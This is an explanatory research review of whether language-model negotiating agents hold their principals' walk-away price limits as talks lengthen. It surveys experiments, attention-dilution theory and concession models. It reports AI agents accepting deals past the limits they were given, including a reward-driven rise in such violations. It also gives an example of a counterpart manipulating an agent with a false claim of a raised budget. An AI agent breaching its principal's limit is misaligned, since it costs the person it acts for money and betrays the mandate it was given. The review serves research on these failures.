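# Do language-model negotiators hold their walk-away limits as a negotiation gets longer?

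## What a walk-away limit is and when it counts as eroding

A walk-away limit is the worst price, or the worst set of terms, that a negotiator may accept. On price, it is the most a buyer may pay or the least a seller may take. A negotiator who cannot get a deal within the limit should leave without one. Economists call it the reservation price. People who use a large language model (a program that generates text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) to negotiate for them usually write the limit into its instructions at the start. The model then trades messages with a counterpart, which may be a person, a scripted program or another model. Whether its offers late in a long exchange respect the limit as firmly as its early ones depends as much on how well it follows instructions as on how well it bargains.

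Models sometimes break their walk-away limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and real estate among themselves. Some buyers paid more than the user's budget, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Whether such a violation is evidence of erosion depends on when it happens, since a model can exceed its budget in the first round as well as the thirtieth.

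In an invented example, a language model is buying a used phone for its principal, the person it acts for, who has set a limit of $500. The model opens at $350, and the negotiation lasts at most ten rounds, where a round is one message, or turn, from each side. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also set a ten-round cap in the bargaining simulator they built to test and train models. Zhu and colleagues allowed thirty rounds.

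### What the limit is worth

The phone buyer's payoff is the limit minus the price if the two sides make a deal, and zero if they do not:

- with a deal: payoff = 500 − price
- with no deal: payoff = 0

A deal at $460 is worth 40 to the buyer, a deal at $500 is worth nothing, and a deal at $530 is worth −30. At exactly $500, the buyer does just as well by leaving. The no-deal outcome covers every way of ending without agreement. In the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues, either side can quit or the rounds can run out, and both sides then get zero.

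Individual rationality requires that the outcome be worth at least as much to each party as no deal (*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, 2026). For the phone buyer, this means never paying more than $500.

The seller has a limit too. If the seller will take no less than $420, any price from $420 to $500 leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal, and that range is the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's floor is $540, the zone is empty, and the only correct result is no deal because any deal would break at least one side's limit. Neither side can see the other's limit, so the buyer cannot tell at the outset whether the zone is empty. Experimenters deliberately include empty zones. Bergemann and colleagues drew the two limits so that about 35 percent of their scenarios had an empty zone, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment the buyer's lowest budget was 80 percent of the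 seller's wholesale cost.

Under the plain formula, a buyer with a $500 limit who pays $501 is one dollar worse off than if they had walked away. Bergemann and colleagues' formal definition sets the payoff of any deal past the limit at minus infinity, so $501 is as unacceptable as $5,000. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the plain formula in *TERMS-Bench*, a test of negotiating models against a simulated counterpart, but also treat the limit as a hard constraint. A hard constraint would suit a principal who has only $500.

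The choice matters when the payoff is used as a training signal. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and with 14 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a reward for each result. The reward gave no credit for the outcome of a deal past the limit or for walking away. The 8-billion model was tested as a seller to OpenAI's o3-mini in scenarios where no price fell within both sides' limits. It broke its limit in 4 percent of negotiations before training, 0.25 percent after imitation and 6.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward, which gave credit for closing deals and did not distinguish a rational exit from an irrational acceptance. The reward alone cannot explain the rise, however, because the 14-billion model stayed at or below 0.25 percent throughout.

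Outside the laboratory, a limit usually has a reason behind it. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, treat the reservation value as what a negotiator receives if the talks fail. In their example, someone who cannot agree with a friend on a restaurant eats a meal from the freezer at home. For the phone buyer, the equivalent could be a shop down the road that sells the same phone for $500. The model experiments normally include no such alternative. The experimenter assigns a number, and if that number stops guiding the model's offers, the model has little else from which to work out its limit again. It may, however, have access to other prices. Buyers in the experiment of Zhu and colleagues receive the retail price. Models in the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues can look up an item's highest and lowest past prices, while a buyer's limit may be as low as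 40 percent of that lowest price. A market price of $700 would not change the phone buyer's limit, but it would make $520 look like a bargain.

### What counts as a violation

A violation is a deal, or a binding offer, worse than the negotiator's walk-away limit. The offer must be binding because negotiators also mention prices when they ask questions ("Would you even consider $520?") or describe the market ("phones like this go for $520"). Zhu and colleagues let their models talk freely and used GPT-4o to extract the current price from each round and judge whether the buyer had accepted. Bergemann and colleagues had models make and answer offers through structured commands that the simulator could parse, and nothing in a message was binding. Their design makes violations easier to count reliably than free conversation does.

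Published violation rates also differ in what they count. Bergemann and colleagues count the negotiations in which an agent accepts a price past its limit. Their figure would not include a $520 offer from the phone buyer that the seller turns down, although the buyer would have been bound had the seller agreed. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of critical violations that combines breaches of the limit with prices outside the permitted range and invalid actions. Neither figure shows in which round the breach occurred.

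Violations are harder to judge when an offer includes extras. Bergemann and colleagues' simulator allows such offers, and its prompt encourages models to explore bonuses and bundles, but the payoff depends only on the price. A buyer whose limit is below $520 would therefore violate it by accepting a phone at $520 with a free $60 case. The buyer's principal might well disagree, but would have needed to set the limit for the whole package.

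### How the limit reaches the model

The model receives its limit as text, normally in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation). Zhu and colleagues' buyer prompt states the budget and adds one rule: "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." Bergemann and colleagues wrote a much longer prompt, with a section on obeying the constraint, the payoff formula and a fixed sequence of checks for the model to run before committing to anything. Because these instructions differ in force, differences in violation rates between the two experiments may come partly from the prompts.

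A model retains nothing from one turn to the next. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that software joins all the messages so far into a single prompt, which the model processes in full each time it replies. Anthropic's *Working with messages* explains that the interface keeps no state, so developers send the entire history with every request. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers, but the model still has to receive the earlier turns again.

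At round one of the phone negotiation, the model processes its instructions, including the line about $500, and whatever the seller has written. At round six, it processes the same instructions, word for word, followed by five rounds of offers, refusals and arguments about battery health. The line about $500 is in the same place, but much more text now follows it, and much of that text is the seller arguing that the buyer should pay more.

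In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, the text starts at about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and grows by about 1,100 a round. After ten rounds it is roughly 13,500 tokens long, and the opening instructions make up less than a fifth of it. A context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes its next message. At this rate of growth, a 16,000-token window would fill up after twelve or thirteen rounds, but current windows are far larger. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists sizes of up to a million tokens, depending on the model, which would last for some 900 rounds. The walk-away limit therefore need not fall out of the window in a negotiation of ordinary length. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which it calls context rot, but it gives no figures, so the warning doesn't show whether 13,500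 tokens is enough to matter.

Software can lose the limit even when the context window has room. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, text that a developer supplies through the "instructions" setting applies only to the current request, and it is absent from the next request even when the developer chains that request to the previous response. A developer who put the $500 limit there once and then chained the turns would have a buyer with no limit from the second turn on. Long conversations can also undergo compaction, where the system replaces earlier parts with a summary, and the summary might omit a limit that the principal gave in an early message. Either fault could produce a string of late violations, which would call for repairing the software and would not show how well the model follows an instruction it receives.

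### What erosion is not

A walk-away limit is eroding if the per-round risk of violating it rises as the negotiation gets longer. The per-round risk is the chance of a violation in a given round, provided the negotiation has reached that round without one. If the phone buyer's risk were 1 percent in round two and 5 percent in round nine, the limit would be eroding. A single $510 offer in round nine would not show erosion, which is a pattern across many negotiations.

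A buyer that moves from $350 to $380, $410 and $440, then settles at $495, has conceded a great deal without eroding its walk-away limit. Negotiators are supposed to concede. Florijn and colleagues derive an optimal sequence of bids that runs from the most valuable to the least and can leave out any bid worth less than the reservation value. The rules of TERMS-Bench even require each side's offers to move only towards the other side.

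Bergemann and colleagues measure a buyer's concession rate as the share of its remaining room that it gives up per round. A buyer with a $500 limit that raises its offer from $350 to $380 gives up $30 of the remaining $150, a rate of 0.2. At any rate below 1, the price gets closer to the limit without passing it. In their tournament of five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate as a buyer, 0.67, and captured the smallest share of the available gains, about 24 percent. Conceding quickly cost Gemini's side money but rarely took it past its limit, and each of the five buyers broke its own limit in fewer than 1 percent of negotiations. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Bergemann and colleagues computed the rate only over valid deals, which excludes any negotiation where the concessions went past the limit.

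Longer negotiations can contain more violations even if the limit doesn't weaken. Suppose the phone buyer has a 2 percent chance of violating the limit in every round. About 18 percent of ten-round negotiations will then include a violation, against 2 percent of one-round negotiations, because there are ten chances for one to occur. The cumulative violation rate, the share of negotiations with a violation by a given round, therefore rises with length even when the chance per round stays the same. Comparing only this rate in long and short negotiations will make a constant risk look like erosion.

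Principals also change their limits. If the person who wants the phone raises the limit from $500 to $550 after round four, a purchase at $530 is within bounds, and scoring it against the original $500 would record a violation that did not happen. If the principal instead cuts the limit to $400 and the model buys at $450, the model has broken the limit in force, but scoring against $500 would miss the violation. Only the principal can change the limit. If a seller writes "your boss told me you can go to $600" and the buyer pays $600 because of this claim, the buyer has committed a violation.

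### Three routes, and several kinds of evidence

Instruction drift means that a model follows early instructions less closely as a conversation goes on, which would loosen the $500 ceiling along with any early rule about tone or format. Position in the context window refers to where the limit appears. The limit stays at the top while thousands of tokens accumulate after it, and the model may use it less reliably from there. Gradual concession is a series of small moves towards the seller. A buyer that sets each offer by adding a little to its last one can go from $495 to $505 as easily as from $485 to $495.

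Any of these could lead to the same $505 offer in round nine, so you can't tell the cause from the offer alone. No published study appears to report violations round by round in long negotiations, which would show erosion directly. Existing studies use quite different designs, and each leaves out something that another supplies.

Tournaments between models provide many negotiations, but the experimenter does not control their length, and negotiations tend to run long when the zone is narrow or the counterpart is stubborn. The counterpart alone can make a large difference. In scenarios with an empty zone, Bergemann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 broke its limit as a seller in 11.5 percent of negotiations against OpenAI's o3, while o3 never broke its limit as a seller against itself. Both pairings had a cap of ten rounds. Experiments that fix the length can separate its effect from these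 others, though they may record only the final price. Records of every offer can show when a buyer passes its limit, but they include few late rounds because the easy negotiations have already closed. Long conversations about other tasks provide many more turns and a direct measure of forgotten instructions, but they have no counterpart who profits when the model forgets. Tests of reminders show whether repeating the limit helps. Because a reminder near the end of the transcript could counter both drift and distance, a success would not show which one it had countered.

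## Why a limit might weaken with length: models and their predictions

Suppose the phone buyer has a 1 percent risk of breaking its $500 limit in every round. Its chance of getting through n rounds without a violation is 0.99ⁿ, so its cumulative violation rate is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose a second buyer's risk is 0.2 percent times the round number, so that it rises from 0.2 percent in round one to 2 percent in round ten and 6 percent in round thirty.

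| Rounds | Cumulative rate, constant 1% risk | Cumulative rate, risk of 0.2% × round number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 61.3% |

Only the second buyer's limit is weakening, yet the two buyers' totals are nearly equal at round ten. With a thousand negotiations per buyer, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

The two buyers differ in their per-round risk. If each buyer has a thousand negotiations that reach round ten, the first should break its limit about nine times in that round and the second about eighteen times. With a hundred negotiations each, the expected counts are one and two, which are too close to tell the buyers apart. The buyers in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament broke their limits in fewer than 1 percent of negotiations overall, so estimating the risk in each round at rates that low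 would take many thousands of long negotiations.

### Long negotiations are a selected group

Because easy negotiations close early, a constant risk can look like a rising one even in round-by-round data.

The pooled risk that a buyer breaks its limit can rise with length even if no buyer's limit weakens. In 800 of 1,000 hypothetical negotiations, the zone of possible agreement is wide, the buyer's risk is 0.2 percent a round, and 30 percent of those still open close with a valid deal each round. In the other 200, the zone is empty, the seller keeps pushing, the risk is 3 percent a round, and neither side leaves. Neither risk changes with the round. The pooled risk is 0.76 percent in round one. By round ten, only about 32 negotiations remain in the first group, against 152 in the second, and the pooled risk has more than tripled to 2.5 percent.

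Florijn and colleagues note that, in negotiation theory, leaving early is irrational when bids carry no penalty, because another bid might still succeed. If both sides reasoned this way, every negotiation with an empty zone would run to the cap.

Stubbornness lengthens negotiations even when a deal is possible. In *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) had simple programs bargain over a price in 200 randomly drawn settings with long deadlines. The two sides' acceptable price ranges always overlapped. The programs that hardly moved until the deadline was near, a style called Boulware, exchanged the most messages and closed the fewest deals.

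Which negotiations last also depends on when the counterpart walks out. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, simulated a broker that buys haulage from trucking companies. One of the scripted companies walks out if the broker has not moved 60 percent of the way through its price range by round eight. Every negotiation with that company that reaches round nine therefore involves a broker that has already conceded at least that much, so the late rounds include no brokers that conceded less to compare it with.

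Selection can also hide erosion. Suppose half the buyers work from a careless prompt and have a 10 percent risk of breaking their limits in each round, while the other half never break theirs. The pooled risk starts at 5 percent. The per-round risk counts only negotiations without an earlier violation, so careless buyers drop out of the count as they break their limits, and the pooled risk falls to 2.8 percent by round ten. Even if the careless buyers' risk rose steadily from 10 to 15 percent over those ten rounds, the pooled risk would still fall, to about 3.5 percent.

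An experimenter can guard against both errors by computing the risk separately for each combination of model, prompt, counterpart and pair of limits. But this splits an already small number of late violations into smaller groups, which is one reason to set the length of each negotiation in advance.

### Attention dilution

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, draws on earlier text through attention. For each token it processes, it gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to one. If all the weights were equal, a prompt of P tokens would get P / (P + t) of the attention after t more tokens. With equal weights, the opening text in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations would get 69 percent after one round, 19 percent after ten and 7 percent after thirty.

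Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, worked out how much of a prompt's influence survives this dilution. The title refers to the no-hair theorem in physics, which holds that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter it formed from. Xiang, an independent researcher, ran the experiments on small open models on one laptop, and none of them involved negotiation.

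The method compares a model's hidden states after two different prompts, each followed by the same text. For the phone buyer, one prompt could set a limit of $500 and the other $600, with the same ten rounds of haggling after each. At every token the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. Because the later text is identical, any difference between the two hidden states comes from the prompt. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. If it shrank to zero, the model would make the same next offer under either limit.

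#### The theorem

Xiang's theorem requires the attention scores, the raw numbers that the model converts into weights, to stay between −B and B. The transformers it covers meet this condition because each layer rescales its input vectors to a standard length before computing the scores. The theorem also assumes that these vectors are never too close to zero before rescaling, since dividing by a tiny length would magnify small differences. Xiang checked this assumption on sequences of about a thousand tokens and found that it held, though only narrowly in the first block of one model, but did not prove it for other texts.

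The proof starts from the formula for a weight. A token with score s gets a weight of e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the tokens the model can see. The top of that fraction is at most e^B and each term in the sum is at least e^(−B), so no token among n can receive more than e^(2B) / n. A prompt of P tokens followed by t others therefore receives at most

- P × e^(2B) / (P + t)

which falls towards zero as t grows.

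This bounds only what the model reads directly from the prompt. Prompt information can also arrive second-hand, when a token early in the later text draws on the prompt and a still later token draws on that one. Xiang calls this route relay. Every layer after the first can add a round of relay, and each round slows the decay only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of t. In a model with L layers, the offset after t tokens is at most

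- C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) / t

where C depends on the model and not on the length of the text. It follows that, given the same later text, the model's predictions for the next token become the same whichever prompt came first.

This implies that after enough haggling, a buyer told its limit is $500 and a buyer told $600 would make the same next offer. But the bound starts to constrain a model only when t is much larger than P × e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In Pythia-160m, a small research model, the typical gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the early layers after training, which makes e^Δ more than ten million. With a gap like that and a 2,500-token prompt, t would have to pass 25 billion tokens, about 25,000 times the length of a million-token context window. As Xiang acknowledges, the theorem therefore gives no numerical prediction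 for a trained model at any practical length.

#### The measured decay

Xiang measured the offset in trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, using hundreds of prompt pairs that differed by one word, by paraphrase, by translation or entirely. Both prompts in a pair were followed by the same Wikipedia passages. The offset shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the later text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At an α of 0.6, doubling the later text leaves 66 percent of the offset, and ten times as much text leaves 25 percent. The offset shrank more slowly in untrained copies of the models, so training had sped up the loss. The variation in hidden states from one passage to another stayed roughly constant, so the prompt's trace also became harder to pick out as the offset shrank.

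The difference between two completely different sentences faded at the same rate as the difference made by changing one word. In a trained Qwen model, a simple linear readout could no longer recover a one-character change after 512 tokens, and limits of $500 and $600 differ by one character.

In Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, the text after the opening grows from 1,100 tokens to 11,000 over ten rounds. If the exponent of 0.6 held there, the trace of the limit would be a quarter as strong after round ten as after round one. It would weaken by a third between rounds one and two but by only 6 percent between rounds nine and ten. This is a long extrapolation, since Xiang's prompts were mostly about thirty tokens long and the text after them never exceeded 2,048 tokens.

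A more serious difficulty is that the Wikipedia passages had nothing to do with the prompts, so a model predicting the next word of an encyclopaedia article has no use for the prompts. A weak trace there doesn't show that a model can't use its limit when the next token is a price. Trained attention can be very selective. Suppose one token in the line about the limit scores 10 points above every other token. Since e^10 is about 22,000, that token gets 90 percent of the weight in a 2,500-token text and 62 percent in a 13,500-token one. With a 17-point advantage, it gets over 99.9 percent at both lengths. Wide gaps between scores leave the theorem without practical force, and they also allow a model to find one line in a long transcript.

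By this arithmetic, other prices could weaken the limit more than length alone. Ten rounds of haggling add about twenty prices to the transcript, one from each side per round. If each scored as highly as the limit, the limit's share would drop from 62 percent to about 5 percent. Pasting in a phone manual would also lengthen the conversation, but it would reduce the limit's share much less.

#### Attention weights as evidence

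Xiang's results suggest that the attention a model pays to the line about the limit is a poor measure of dilution. In untrained Pythia-160m, beyond the first layer, 73 to 97 percent of the offset that remained late in the text had arrived by relay, so the weights on the prompt missed most of the prompt's influence. In the trained model, much of the weight went to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the very first one, that collect attention without carrying anything specific to the prompt. The weights matched the measured forgetting only from about step 512 to step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. A buyer could therefore lose its limit while attending heavily to the system prompt, or still follow it while attending lightly.

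#### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang cancelled the dilution. Adding log k to a token's score multiplies its weight by k before the model scales the weights to sum to one. Xiang added log((q + 1) / P) to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where q is the current position in the text, so that the boost grew as fast as dilution shrank the prompt's share.

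In trained Pythia-160m, the boost lowered the decay exponent in a late layer from 0.65 to 0.25. A control that gave the same boost to the first stretch of the later text lowered it only to 0.53, so forgetting in these networks depends largely on dilution. The boost also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 percent, compared with 10 percent for the control. At half strength, the boost lowered the exponent to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6 percent. Tuning the boost separately for each attention head stopped the decay but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent.

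Xiang then tried milder boosts on models trained to follow instructions. Told to answer only in French and made to produce 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct stayed fully in French in 31 percent of samples without the boost and 94 percent with it. In eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English, the 1.5-billion-parameter version stayed fully in French 78 percent of the time with no boost, and 84 and 91 percent with growing boosts of two strengths. Constant boosts of the same average size gave 84 and 88 percent. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so the gap between 78 and 91 percent is about four conversations, and Xiang treats it as a trend.

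If erosion happens because the prompt's share of attention keeps shrinking, a boost that grows with the text should do better in late turns than a constant one. Over the last three turns, the French share was 0.90 and 0.96 with the growing boosts and 0.94 with both constant ones. The model seems to benefit from more attention to its instructions at any length. This is weaker support for a mechanism that worsens with length, although eight turns may be too few to show one.

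The boost also made the larger model write about the instruction itself more often. In the forced-length test, the share of outputs that did so in their second half rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. A phone buyer that did this while bargaining could reveal its $500 limit to the seller.

Speaking French is also easier to sustain than a walk-away limit, because each French sentence makes the next one more likely to be French. When Xiang let models write freely, a classifier that saw only a short window of the output could still identify the prompt's language with over 80 percent accuracy after 512 tokens, but it could not identify the prompt's details. A limit doesn't get this reinforcement because the buyer has to keep it secret. For example, offers of $350, $380 and $410 fit a limit of $450 as well as one of $600.

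Experiments on long conversations measure the drift and how it depends on where an instruction appears. Some researchers model the drift as levelling off, in which case the risk of breaking the limit would rise for some rounds and then hold steady.

### Gradual concession

A buyer can also pass its limit by moving towards the seller one step at a time. The standard formula for such moves is the time-dependent concession function of Faratin and colleagues. For a buyer it is:

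- offer at time t = low + α(t) × (limit − low)
- α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (the smaller of t and T, divided by T)^(1/β)

Here "low" is the bottom of the buyer's price range, T is the deadline, κ sets how far into the range the opening offer lies at time zero, and β sets the shape of the curve. Because α(t) never exceeds 1 and reaches 1 at the deadline, the curve ends at the walk-away limit.

Suppose the phone buyer's range is $350 to $500, κ is zero, the deadline is round ten and β is 1. The buyer starts from $350 and adds $15 a round, so it offers $365 in round one and $425 in round five. A β below 1 gives the Boulware style. With β at 0.5, the buyer offers only $387.50 in round five and makes most of its concessions late. A β above 1 gives a "conceder", and with β at 2 the round-five offer is about $456. All three buyers offer $500 in round ten.

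In this model the limit does not weaken, and the risk of a violation is zero in every round, even though late offers are close to the limit by design. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings used the same function in a companion paper, *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, and proved that two such programs with the same deadline and overlapping price ranges always reach a deal over a single issue. Neither has to go past its limit to do so.

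The term "the smaller of t and T" keeps the offer at $500 after the deadline, however long the talks continue. A buyer that keeps adding $15 a round without checking its limit would offer $515 in round eleven. Without this cap, the Boulware buyer would offer $531.50 in that round, because it concedes fastest as it reaches the limit, and the early conceder would offer about $507.

The same fault would affect acceptances. In Faratin and colleagues' model, an agent accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the counter-offer it is about to make. A buyer about to offer $515 would therefore accept $510 from the seller. The record would show that the buyer broke its $500 limit by accepting, though it had never offered more than $500.

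A language model does not compute α(t) unless its developer builds the formula in. It writes each offer after a transcript that contains its earlier ones, so after offering $455, $470, $485 and $500, it might continue the pattern with $515. Researchers can test whether models continue such patterns past their limits by examining offer-by-offer records and fitting curves to them. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) raises another possibility, that a negotiator acts on a different limit from the one it was given, in which case its offers could stop at the wrong price.

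Faratin and colleagues also describe imitative tactics, in which an agent matches the other side's moves. If the seller opens at $900 and comes down by $20 a round, a buyer that raises its offer by the same amount goes from $350 to $510 in eight rounds. Faratin and colleagues keep such a buyer within its limit by restricting every imitative offer to the agent's acceptable range. Without that restriction, the seller could choose a high opening price and the size of its cuts, and so control when the buyer broke its limit.

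A developer can also set the end point short of the limit. In the freight system of Nguyen and colleagues, a formula computes every price and the language model only puts it into words. The broker concedes towards a target price, and its walk-away limit is a separate, higher ceiling. In their simulations, the target was midway between floor and ceiling, which would be $425 for the phone buyer. The formula does not move offers past the target, however many rounds follow.

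Another rule in their system would be risky if a developer applied it to the limit. A pricing update can lower the target during the talks. If the broker has already offered more than the new target, it holds its last offer, because carriers see a retraction as bad faith. Under the same rule, a phone buyer who had offered $450 would keep offering it after the principal cut the limit to $400. Longer negotiations leave more time for such a change, so they could produce more violations of this kind even if the model forgot nothing and conceded nothing further.

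The buyer that adds $15 regardless has a per-round risk of zero through round ten, then is certain to violate its limit in round eleven if the talks are still going. They continue that long only if the seller has turned down $500, so these violations occur in the hard negotiations that selection leaves in the late rounds. Pooling buyers with different paces spreads out the jump in risk. Buyers who add $30, $20, $15 and $10 a round from $350 pass $500 in rounds six, eight, eleven and sixteen. With equal numbers of each and no early deals, the pooled risk is 25 percent in round six, 33 percent in round eight, 50 percent in round eleven and 100 percent in round sixteen. A wider spread of paces would fill in the gaps between these rounds, and the curve would look like a slow weakening of the limit. Plotting the risk against the room left below the limit, instead of the round number, would show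 that almost all the violations happen when that room runs out.

### What each model predicts

Adding neutral text, such as a pasted phone manual, lengthens the context without adding offers, so it should affect dilution but not concession. Restating the limit puts it close to where the model writes its next offer. The predictions for dilution assume that a weaker trace of the limit makes a violation more likely, an assumption Xiang did not test.

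| Model | Per-round risk | Effect of inserting neutral text | Effect of restating the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | Flat | None | No greater late than early |
| Selection by difficulty | Flat within each kind of negotiation, rising when they are pooled | None | No greater late than early |
| Attention dilution | Rises with the amount of text, fastest at first | Raises the risk, perhaps only slightly if attention is selective | Lowers the risk at once, then wears off as more text follows |
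| Concession function with the limit as end point | Zero in every round | None | None |
| Steady pace without consulting the limit | Zero until the offers reach the limit, then close to certain | None | None, unless it makes the model check the limit, in which case the offers stop there |

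## Experiments that change how long a negotiation lasts

Hard negotiations tend to run long, so isolating the effect of length requires making negotiations longer without making them harder. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, come closest to doing this. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract, and in one arm they got the same nine models to bargain for longer over the same goods.

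### A limit the model has to calculate

In this game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two bargain over a quantity and a single payment for the whole order. In each round, one side proposes a contract and the other accepts or rejects it, and then they swap roles. If ten rounds pass without a deal, both get zero.

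Both prompts tell the model that it cannot accept a contract on which its profit is negative. This walk-away limit changes with the size of the order, unlike the phone buyer's $500. Making 40 units costs the seller $1,200, so it may not accept less for them. The buyer has to allow for the chance that some units go unsold. With low demand, an order of 40 units brings in $2,160.63 on average, so the buyer may pay no more than that. The zone of possible agreement is wide and never empty.

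Liang and Xu call a deal irrational if either side's expected profit is negative. Such a deal violates that side's walk-away limit, but the count excludes loss-making offers that the other side rejected. In the main part of the experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself, and 2,136 of the 2,160 negotiations ended in a deal.

| Tier | Model | Mean rounds to a deal | Loss-making deals |
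|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 0.0% |
| Flagship | Gemini-3-Pro | 3.31 | 0.0% |
| Flagship | GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 1.7% |
| Mid-tier | Gemini-3-Flash | 3.11 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini | 2.43 | 0.0% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 36.2% |
| Baseline | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.48 | 20.0% |
| Baseline | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.45 | 2.9% |

The baseline models, each company's previous generation, signed loss-making deals 19.2 percent of the time and averaged 2.75 rounds. The mid-tier models signed them 0.6 percent of the time and averaged 2.93 rounds. The flagship models never signed one and averaged 3.25 rounds. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B account for nearly all the losses, and they are the only two of the nine that are not reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

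### Comparing one model with another

The flagship models had the longest talks but the best record on violations, so longer talks don't seem to cause more violations regardless of the model. Deals between flagship models from different companies show a similar pattern. Only three of the 1,440 lost money for either side. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, and deals took the fewest rounds in the pairings where it sold. They averaged 2.35 rounds when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro and 4.70 when the two swapped roles. Differences in ability most likely explain both patterns, since a weaker model may settle early and also make arithmetic mistakes.

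The pattern reverses in a separate comparison of Qwen3 models. The 14-billion-parameter model had both the longest talks (4.28 rounds) and the most loss-making deals (5.4 percent). The 32-billion model took 3.26 rounds and had 1.7 percent.

None of this rules out erosion within a single model. Suppose a flagship model's risk of a violation is 0.01 percent in round one and doubles every round, reaching about 5 percent by round ten. If all 720 of the flagship models' deals had closed in round three, we would expect only about half a violation in total. The record of zero violations is therefore what we would expect whether the limit never weakens or weakens badly in rounds that few negotiations reach.

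### Lengthening the talks of the same models

The main prompts include a discount factor, which shrinks a negotiator's payoff with each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 agreed in round three counts as $81. Discounting doesn't change the walk-away limit, because a deal that loses money still loses money after discounting. Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting from the prompts, ran another 540 negotiations with the nine models, and compared them with the 540 in which both sides had a factor of 0.9.

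| Models | Rounds, with discounting | Loss-making deals, with discounting | Rounds, without | Loss-making deals, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 3.39 | 7.4% | 4.02 | 5.3% |
| Baseline | 2.83 | 22.4% | 3.66 | 16.5% |
| Mid-tier | 3.42 | 0.6% | 3.92 | 0.0% |
| Flagship | 3.88 | 0.0% | 4.45 | 0.0% |

Without discounting, talks were longer in every tier and the share of loss-making deals fell. The rise in rounds is far too large to be due to chance. The fall in loss-making deals, from about 39 to about 28, is not statistically significant, and the change in their share could be anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of about 1, given sampling error. The models signed roughly 2 loss-making deals per hundred rounds with discounting and 1.3 without it. If the rate had stayed at 2, the longer talks would have produced about 46 such deals, and more if the risk per round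 had risen.

This is the most direct evidence against erosion in any of these experiments, but it is weak. The extra length is only 0.6 of a round. GPT-4o-mini accounted for most of the losses, and its talks hardly lengthened, from 3.36 rounds to 3.50. Its loss-making share still fell from 54 to 42 percent, so something other than length must have caused that fall. Gemini-2.5-Flash lengthened its talks the most, from 2.77 rounds to 4.62, but it signed only one loss-making deal in sixty in the shorter talks and none in the longer ones.

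Besides changing the pace, removing the discount factor took a formula out of the prompt, which left the model less to calculate, and took away a reason to settle quickly. Either change could reduce losses and so hide a harmful effect of length. Liang and Xu do not try to separate these influences. They present the condition without discounting as a check on whether their main findings still hold.

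The main experiment's prompts also gave the two sides four different pairs of discount factors. Talks were longest when both factors were 0.9, averaging 3.39 rounds, compared with 2.63 to 3.09 in the other three settings. The rate of loss-making deals was 7.4 percent in the 0.9 setting. Subtracting that setting from the published totals leaves a rate of about 6.2 percent for the other three combined. Per hundred rounds, the two rates are almost identical, at about 2 loss-making deals each. This is consistent with a constant risk per round, although the difference between 7.4 and 6.2 percent is within sampling error.

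Widening the zone of possible agreement had a much larger effect than any of these changes in length. Another arm, run only on the OpenAI models, doubled the retail price to $120. A low-demand buyer could then pay up to about $4,321 for 40 units, and since the seller's costs stayed the same, the zone for that order became more than three times as wide. A model could therefore misjudge a price by hundreds of dollars and still make a profit. GPT-4o-mini's talks lengthened from 3.40 to 3.82 rounds, yet its share of loss-making deals fell from 36.2 percent to 11.8 percent.

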